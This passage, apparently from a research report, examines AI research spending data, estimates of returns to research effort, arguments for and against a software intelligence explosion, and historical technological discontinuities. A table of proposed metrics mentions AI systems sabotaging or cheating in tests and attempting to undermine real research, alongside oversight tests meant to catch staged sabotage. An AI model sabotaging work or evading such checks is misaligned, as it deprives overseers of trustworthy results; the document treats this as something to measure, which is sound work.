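Defence budgets have the same problem. Acquisition Talk explains that the Pentagon's AI spending is hard to pin down because AI has no budget line and the projects are scattered across many programmes. The estimate of just over $4 billion for fiscal 2020 was seven times the figure four years earlier, so the earlier figure must have been under $600 million. In 2024 prices, that is around $750 million, not far above the $607 million that the Defense Department spent on AI in 1988. Military AI funding may have grown very little for almost three decades and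 then risen sharply. But officials also have a reason to call a project AI when AI is popular and something else when it is not, so part of the jump may be relabelling. Spending on secret programmes is also unknown.

The US government has since begun to publish its own count of federal AI research investments. SCSP (2024), a policy group that studies technological competition with China, cites the official figures for fiscal years 2019 to 2024. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* explains that they appear in a supplement to the president's budget that Congress requires each year. This series would be the natural starting point for a better federal figure for the 2020s. It can't continue the series from the 1980s, because nobody has applied the modern definition to the old budgets.

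Federal figures are also less representative of AI research spending now. In the period that the National Research Council studied, federal money made up the vast majority of university funding for computing research and a substantial part of the funding for all US computing research. A federal series is therefore a reasonable guide to academic AI in the 1980s, but it would be a poor guide to a field in which one company spends $19 billion a year.

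### Which prices to use

Consumer prices rose about tenfold between the mid-1960s and 2024, while the price index for the whole US economy rose only about sevenfold. Using the second index would lower the 1960s entry from $8 million a year to $5.5 million, which matters little compared with the gaps in coverage.

The price of computing matters far more than consumer prices. A consumer price index measures what else the money could have bought, but forecasters usually want to know how much research it paid for. Computers have become cheaper while nearly everything else has become more expensive, and a researcher in 1971 couldn't have bought today's training runs at any price. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of more than 30 million in fifty years.

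The best solution is probably to split each budget, adjusting salaries by researchers' pay and spending on computing by the price of computing. This is possible, at least roughly, for OpenAI in 2025, but for Project MAC it would require checking the archives for how much of the AI money went on machines.

Prices can also change within a year. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term computing commitments, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year agreements. Part of the recent growth in Anthropic's spending therefore came from higher prices, and its computing power must have grown more slowly than its spending.

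### Can publication counts fill the gaps?

An advantage of publication data is that it goes back to the 1960s without a break. According to Muehlhauser and Sinick, AI publications doubled every five years until around 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. Annual growth therefore slowed from at least 15% to about 8%. AI's share of computer science publications stayed roughly the same from 1990 to 2010, so growth slowed across computer science as well.

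Counts like these are decent evidence of the academic field's size over several decades, but much worse evidence of spending. Federal AI funding rose 2.6-fold between 1984 and 1988, while publications growing at 15% a year would have risen by about 75%. NSF's Information and Intelligent Systems budget grew more than sixfold in the fifteen years to 2011, or more than fourfold after inflation, while AI publications grew 3.4-fold over nearly the same period. The cost of a paper evidently changes. Companies also keep much of their research secret, so a laboratory can double its budget without publishing more.

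Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of research spending. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related US patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996. They grew 22% a year during a period when the market for LISP machines collapsed and DARPA's information sciences budget fell. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of this growth. Most of the patents belonged to large manufacturers, which were putting AI into other products.

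Still, a missing spending figure can be roughly estimated from the number of publications, which grew at least sixteenfold between 1967 and 1987. If the real cost of a paper stayed the same, federal AI spending in 1967 was at most a sixteenth of its 1987 level, or $44 million in 2024 prices. The guess from MIT's budget is below that limit, at about $31 million a year in the same prices for ARPA's four main centres. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck, because the guess assumes that the four centres had equal budgets and the limit assumes that the real cost of a paper stayed the same for twenty years.

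## How much progress does additional research effort buy?

In software, doubling the research effort seems to produce anything from a 1.8-fold improvement (the estimate for chess programs) to an 11-fold one (for SAT solvers). The estimates closest to modern AI fall in between, but they are too rough to show whether doubling the effort at least doubles the result. Forecasters want to know because, if it does, AI systems that did their own research might improve faster and faster.

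Estimating how much progress additional research effort buys requires data on both effort and progress for the same years. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models ends in 2023, while OpenAI's accounts cover 2024 and 2025. Dividing one growth rate by the other would attribute progress made by 2023 to money spent in later years.

### The research production equation

Economists usually relate the two series with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways to fit it to data. In slightly simplified notation, it is

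growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

- *A* is the level of technology, such as how much useful work a program gets out of a given computer.
- *E* is research effort, in researchers, money or some other input measure.
- *λ* is how strongly progress responds to more effort at the same moment. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
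- *β* is how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. If *β* is 0.5, a fourfold better technology improves half as fast for the same effort.
- *θ* is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Now suppose that technology and effort have both been growing at steady rates, *g*_A and *g*_E. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. But *A*^(−*β*) shrinks at the rate *β* × *g*_A, while *E*^*λ* grows at the rate *λ* × *g*_E. These have to cancel out, which gives

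*r* = *λ* / *β* = *g*_A / *g*_E

This ratio, *r*, measures the returns to research effort. In the long run, technology doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. A forecaster can estimate *r* from the growth rates of technology and effort without knowing *λ* or *β* separately.

For example, suppose efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.5-fold. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If effort grows fourfold instead, *r* is about 0.8. Both figures for effort are realistic, because OpenAI's research spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. The growth of efficiency is even less certain, so the table goes up to Ho's best guess of tenfold.

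| Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* if effort grows 2.5-fold | *r* if effort grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3× | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 10× | 2.51 | 1.66 |

A spending series that misses half the money every year still has the right growth rate, so it gives the right *r*. But a change in coverage distorts the growth rate, and coverage changes from row to row in the table of spending by decade. Errors also matter more in short series. If spending triples in a year but the first year's figure is 20% too high, measured growth is only 2.5-fold and *r* comes out 20% too high. Over ten years of growth at that rate, the first figure would have to be too high by a factor of six to cause the same error in *r*.

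The shortcut also works only when growth is steady. When effort suddenly starts growing faster, progress takes time to catch up, and until it does, the ratio is too low. This makes the shortcut less reliable for AI, where spending has surged.

### Why a value of 1 matters

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the number of researchers would depend directly on how efficient AI software is, unlike today. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* would be proportional to *A*. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* substitutes this into the equation, which makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner if *r* is above 1, meaning *λ* is larger than *β*, and later if *r* is below 1.

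Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, there would then be infinitely many doublings within eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the process first, though nobody knows how far away they are.

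In their version of the equation, which sets *λ* to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is 11% shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about nine months. With an *r* of 0.8, each is 19% longer. Progress is still very fast in the first year, with between six and seven doublings, but there are only about three in the second. These two values of *r* come from the earlier example, where they differed only because effort grew 2.5-fold in one case and fourfold in the other. Ordinary errors in spending or staffing data can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

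The timing depends on more than *r*. If *λ* and *β* are both half as large, *r* stays the same but the acceleration is much more gradual. The starting speed also matters, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial jump in speed as a separate parameter from the returns.

### Eighteen times as many researchers for Moore's law

The best-known study of research returns, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), concerns computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. To estimate how much research this took, Bloom and colleagues divided the combined research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the earnings of graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.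 That number rose 18-fold by 2014 while growth stayed steady, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 6.8% a year.

Other fields showed the same pattern. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in raising crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed somewhat.

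For chip research, *r* is high. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so *r* is about 5. Progress did get much harder, but effort didn't have to grow nearly as fast as the technology did. The same kind of calculation for the whole economy gives an *r* of only about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

In the chip study, the estimate of *r* also depends heavily on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggested was about semiconductors, effort rose eightfold. With one broader definition, it rose 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold rise, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. These choices move *r* from about 7 down to 2.6. This matters little for chips, because every version is well above 1. For AI software, where the estimates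 are close to 1, a similar choice between one laboratory and the whole field could easily determine whether *r* is above or below 1.

Dividing research spending by graduates' earnings makes sense for a field that mostly hires people. It also partly allows for a fall in the quality of researchers, because less talented researchers earn less and so add less to the total. It suits AI much less well, since more than half of OpenAI's research budget goes on computing. As salaries rise and computing gets cheaper, dividing all spending by salaries understates how fast research effort has grown, and so overstates *r*.

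Bloom and colleagues left out some technologies because they couldn't find a good enough measure of research input. They wanted to include the price of light, which has a famous long record. But light became cheaper because of research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to build a series that would capture all of it. Bloom and colleagues say they abandoned several other cases for the same reason, in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote.

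### Estimates for software

Epoch AI applied the equation to five kinds of software. Computer chess has by far the best data, thanks to Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. Its developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Epoch AI converted these estimates into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, which gives a detailed record of efficiency from 2013 to 2024. It measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

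The other four fields have much less data. The only output figure is an average growth rate over several years, and the input is the number of different authors who published on the subject. Epoch AI started with a wide range of plausible values for *r* and used that single growth rate to update it. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates.

| Field | What improved | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing time for a given strength | 0.83 |
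| Linear programming | Solving speed | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Training data for a given score | 1.6 |
| SAT solving | Solving speed | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The standard error for chess is 0.15, so a 90% range would run from about 0.6 to 1.1. The equivalent range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the five estimates is statistically significantly different from 1. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where the estimate is slightly below 1. That is reasonable given the quality of the data, but modern AI development probably resembles computer vision more than Stockfish. One growth rate per field is also too little data to test whether the equation fits.

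The efficiency measures also don't quite fit the argument for an explosion, which is about running more AI researchers on the same computers. The vision estimate is about the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much data a system needs.

Choosing an input measure is harder still. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and this makes *r* look smaller. Erdil and colleagues found that often no input measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (a *λ* of zero), so the data often can't show which measure is best. Presumably research does have an effect, and the series are too short and noisy to detect it.

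### The case for a software explosion

Eth and Davidson make the fullest argument that *r* for AI is above 1. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and ask what would happen if the stock of computers then stayed fixed.

For the output, they assumed that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months. This is between the eight-month figure for training language models and an estimate that the cost of running one halves about every four months. They based *r* mainly on the vision estimate, supported by the other four and by a rough calculation for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family improved by 28% a year on very large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so *r* would be around 4.

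That last calculation deserves very little weight, as Eth and Davidson more or less say. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the survey left out most of machine learning. The result also depends on the size of the problem. For problems with a million items, the median improvement was 15% a year, and the same method gives an *r* of about 2. For a thousand items, the median was 6% a year, which gives an *r* of about 0.9.

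Eth and Davidson then made two upward adjustments. Efficiency figures for training leave out later improvements, such as better fine-tuning and tools around the model, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed stock of computers, and put the chance of a software explosion in that case at 30% to 60%.

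The adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so the conclusion rests on judgement at least as much as on data. Still, their argument doesn't require anything unusual. They point out that *r* has historically been about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because they include gains that came from mass production and manufacturing experience rather than research.

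They also note that progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. If software first doubles in a month and *r* is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is about a 30-fold improvement in just under a year, starting from systems that could already replace AI researchers.

### Researchers need computers too

The most important objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Historical estimates of *r* come from decades in which computing power was growing quickly. If it stopped growing, software progress might slow even with unlimited researchers.

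The simplest way to model this is to let effort combine labour *L* with computing power for experiments *K*:

*E* = *L*^(1 − *a*) × *K*^*a*

Under standard economic assumptions, *a* is roughly the share of the research budget spent on computing, which was at least 55% at OpenAI in 2025. When AI takes over the research, better software multiplies *L* but doesn't change *K*. Effort then grows in proportion to *A*^(1 − *a*), and an explosion requires *r* × (1 − *a*) to exceed 1. If *a* is 0.55, *r* has to exceed 2.2, and of the five software estimates, only the one for SAT solving is that high. Multiplying Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 by the same 0.45 gives 0.45 to 1.8, which is close to the range they reached by judgement.

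Measuring effort by headcount makes things worse. Suppose a laboratory's staff doubles each year, its computing power for experiments quadruples and its software becomes three times as efficient. Counting only the staff gives an *r* of 1.6, so someone who had only the staffing records would expect an explosion. Counting both inputs, effort grows 2.9-fold and *r* is almost exactly 1. If computing power then stopped growing, *r* would fall to about 0.46.

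Even this formula may be too generous, because it lets labour replace computing power without limit. Economists often use another one in which the scarcer input eventually sets the pace. If *L* and *K* are multiples of their present amounts and matter equally at the start, the pace of progress could be

(½ × *L*^(−0.2) + ½ × *K*^(−0.2))^(−5)

times what it is now. With a thousand times the labour and the same computing power, progress is about ten times as fast. With unlimited labour, it can never be more than 32 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a cap of about 30 for a formula of this kind. Thirty years of software progress in one year would still be extraordinary, but it wouldn't keep accelerating. The exponent of −0.2 measures how badly labour substitutes for computing power, and the cap is very sensitive to it. With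 −0.4, it would be less than six.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. They also suggest that AI researchers might design better experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

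The last reply is the weakest, because most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues traced came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. A researcher with only small computers would have had much less reason to adopt them. Eth and Davidson also concede that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale as larger computers arrived. With a fixed stock of computers, researchers would have no new scale to explore.

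The largest models take months to train, which would also slow a process in which each generation of AI builds the next. If better software makes each training run shorter than the last, training time delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. For example, if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs is over in 20 months. However, shortening the runs uses up part of the efficiency gain, which leaves less for improving the models.

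### How many researchers can work at once?

The standard equation also, oddly, allows any amount of progress in any amount of time, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because somebody has to identify, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

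A *λ* below 1 doesn't solve this problem, because each additional researcher then helps less than the last but there is still no ceiling. Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem, work on it at the same time and combine their results. At any moment, either the number of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the limit in the past, so the historical data contain little evidence about the limit set by parallelization technology.

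His model has three possible outcomes when AI takes over research:

- If the ability to work in parallel improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

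An *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of computers, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. The historical estimates are therefore less useful to people who expect an explosion than to people who don't.

AI systems doing research may work together better than human researchers, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and notes without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this. However, copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may all try the same bad idea. Some steps also have to happen in order, since each stage of a training run depends on the one before.

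Almost nobody has measured how well AI research can be split among many researchers working at the same time. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Because the period is short, the results would mostly reflect crowding rather than ideas getting harder to find.

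Ho and Whitfill had already argued in an Epoch AI newsletter in November 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further analysis of existing data. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* agrees that the data and models are flawed but is much more pessimistic about near-term experiments. Present AI systems probably can't do all of AI research, so any experiment with them will show diminishing returns, which wouldn't show what happens with later systems that can. This is a fair objection to experiments on the full loop, but it has less force against experiments on its parts. For instance, one could test how much human researchers slow down with a tenth of their computing power, which requires no AI researchers.

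### Counting research done by AI

AI also makes research effort harder to measure. If a laboratory's staff grows by half in a year while AI tools double what each person gets done, effort triples but headcount grows only 1.5-fold. If efficiency also triples, the true *r* is 1, but an estimate based on headcount would be 2.7. Measuring effort in researcher-years will therefore increasingly overstate returns as AI does more of the work.

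This is probably happening already. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, found that leading companies use AI to speed up their research and often use new models internally before releasing them. Epoch AI measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that represented a very large amount of work. They did so on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

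Spending figures include AI labour, because they include the cost of the chips it runs on. But they don't separate chips that run AI researchers from chips that run experiments, and the argument about bottlenecks depends on that distinction.

In March 2026, Alan Chan and four co-authors proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The ratings below come from that paper. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the data, and sensitivity is how reluctant it would be to share them.

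| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | High | Low |
| Comparison with people | Results of AI, human and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | How often AI sabotages or cheats in tests | High | Low to moderate |
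| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of the time AI saves them | High | Low |
| Major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, and when staff found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
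| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and how performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | Amounts for training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
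| Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Many of these measures are about whether people can still supervise the research. The ones useful for estimating returns are headcount, researchers' time, compute use and the capital share.

None of these measures would be enough alone. The capital share rises when AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company trains a larger model or when chips become more expensive. Headcount might not fall for a long time, because human researchers become more valuable while AI still needs them for a few essential tasks. Compute use is the most informative measure. If AI systems working inside the company use a growing share of compute relative to those serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Data on compute use would also separate AI labour from experiments, which spending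 figures can't do.

This information is also among the figures companies least want to share, because it would show competitors what resources they have and how well they use them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped publishing even the compute for their main training runs. Chan and his co-authors therefore suggest that governments collect data on the capital share and the use of compute confidentially, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders could make rough estimates of headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, and of the use of compute from what companies spend.

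Industry totals would be enough to calculate *r*, because the calculation uses only growth rates. But companies would have to use the same categories every year, and someone would have to check the figures, because a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

Even with full disclosure, a forecaster would need a rate for converting AI work into human work to add the two together. The staff surveys come closest to providing one, but researchers may overestimate how much a new tool helps them, then underestimate its help once they are used to it. The surveys also miss any task that people no longer think of as part of their job.

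## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

Technologies have jumped far ahead of their trends fairly rarely, but often enough that forecasters can't ignore the possibility. AI Impacts found at least one clear jump worth more than a century of earlier progress in 12 of the 38 historical trends it examined (32%). The share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts mostly looked where someone already suspected a jump. A rougher study with a less selective sample gives an estimate near 10%.

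These jumps, or discontinuities, are single advances that put a technology many years ahead of its previous trend. The equation economists use for research progress does not account for them, and extrapolating the trend will not predict them.

### What the study was for

AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI is likely to jump far ahead of its trend on the way to human-level ability. Its main report, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), argues that a jump would make advanced AI more likely to arrive early, surprise people and shift power sharply. Strategists who expect a jump should work on warning signs and preparation, and worry less about when present trends will reach human level.

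A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that AI could improve very quickly along a predictable curve, without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that many of the older arguments for a sudden take-off also support a fast but continuous one.

The study also bears on the intelligence explosion, mainly on how one would begin. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace explained that an explosion could come without warning only if AI's ability to help with AI research had already jumped from poor to very good. If abilities of that kind rarely jump, she reasoned, people should see the explosion building up.

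### From a suggestion to a number of years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover magazine reported that AI Impacts also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong examples. Around fifty of the suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished.

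A suggestion such as "the cotton gin" can be measured in several ways, including the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries. The team preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. It excluded metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because jumps in those are easy to find.

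At each data point, a researcher then decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and how far back the current trend went. The past rate is the average over that period. The size of a jump is

(new record − old record) / past progress per year − years since the old record

with logarithms of the records if the trend is exponential.

Suspension bridges are a simple example, using figures from *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020). The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by just over 500 metres. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 132 years. It took two, so the bridge was about 130 years ahead of its trend.

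The size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of curve. On an exponential curve, the same growth in spans was 1.1% a year, and the bridge was only about 54 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend and "large" if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend. A large jump may not be robust if the data are sparse. Book production in Europe, for instance, has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the trend isn't very surprising.

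### Ten events

The 38 trends came from about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
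| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
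| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) warns that much of the data is unreliable and that she had corrected enough errors to expect that others remain. She would still be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

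The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends on the old trend as much as on the new advance. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. It still counts as a jump of two thousand years, because ships had been getting faster so slowly. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been quicker than the cable.

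### Explosives, ships and cars

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Davey (2017), in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, reports Grace's early calculation of the jump. In the 1,100 years before 1945, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT doubled less than twice. Nuclear weapons then doubled it more than eleven times at once. At the earlier rate of 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken about 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, and at more than 3,000 under other ways of drawing the trend.

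Explosive power per dollar shows no such jump. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, so the comparison understates the cost of conventional weapons, but it gives no reason to think that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power much cheaper.

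AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests an explanation. People search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they can usually find many small ones, so progress on those measures is smooth. Armies cared more about cost than about power per kilogram. The idea is plausible, but a few rough prices are weak evidence for it.

For ships, the size of the jump depends almost entirely on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long record for civilian ships, so it used the size trend for the Royal Navy's largest warships. These had been growing by less than half a percent a year, which puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the trend.

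But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* found that a hyperbola fits the warships better. A hyperbola grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date, here about 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead, the most that any ship launched in 1858 could have been, because the curve passes every possible size by 1869. Actual ship sizes fell below the curve soon afterwards. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a longer ship for 41 years.

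A forecaster in 1850 would have had little reason to choose the hyperbola, even though it is easy to see afterwards. Korzekwa says the team disagreed about what it was trying to learn, and he distinguishes describing how progress happened from simulating what someone could have predicted at the time. The answer for ships differs between the two. AI forecasters are in the same position as the forecaster in 1850, so the simulation seems more relevant to them.

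In the land speed record, by contrast, a dramatic change barely registers as a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of even ten years when it fits one straight line to the whole history, and a largest jump of 25 years when it fits several. Yet when jet-propelled cars took over in 1964, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164, so one year at the new rate was worth about 91 years at the old one. The increase came from a series of records in quick succession, and no single car was very far ahead of the last. Grace admitted to Filan that it isn't quite clear what counts as progress happening "in one go".

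### What the jumps had in common

Jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. In a typical case, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this pattern holds, people who see a jump should expect more fast progress soon. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check.

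Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or of basic science. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting moderate and doubtful ones, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. This fits the idea that progress is smoothest where people care most. Some of the records were for unusual goals. Germany built the Paris Gun in the First World War to frighten Parisians. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Such a weapon may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it was worth building.

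Several jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged by 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop, because none could fly the 1,600 or so miles. The first plane that could, in 1919, crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

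The record speed for crossing the ocean also jumped far ahead of its trend in 1957, when missiles overtook aircraft. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series reached 288 knots. The record could jump without a sudden improvement in rockets, and Grace thinks someone tracking their speed and range could have predicted it.

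A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped far ahead of its trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. Penicillin did not produce a sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis. The previous drug was unpleasant, but it worked about as well for patients who took it.

### Why the study gives no base rate

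The 32% covers only technologies that already looked likely to have jumped, so a forecaster can't use it as the base rate for a technology she knows nothing else about. AI Impacts offers it as a loose upper bound. The true rate could still be higher, because the team examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, reading briefly about each one and judging whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, including 12 with "big" jumps, such as aviation, radar and printing. He assumed that a third of the big ones would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust. That gives 4 out of 50, which he rounded to 10%.

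His sample is better, but his measurements are worse because he relied mostly on Wikipedia and his own judgement. His estimate can be partly checked against the work of AI Impacts, which had investigated seven of the technologies he considered plausible big jumps and found large robust jumps in three. Applying that share to all 12 of his plausible jumps gives about five out of 50, so his assumption of a third was reasonable, though seven cases are very few.

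In AI Impacts' data, the average chance of a large robust jump was about 0.1% per year in any one trend. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of all progress. The 14% is the most relevant of these figures for estimating the chance that a particular level of AI ability, such as human level, falls within a jump, because a jump passes many levels at once. It is subject to the same selection bias as the 32%. If jumps are only a third as common as in AI Impacts' sample, as Sempere's estimate very roughly suggests, the chance is nearer 5%.

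### Do smooth trends mean smooth AI?

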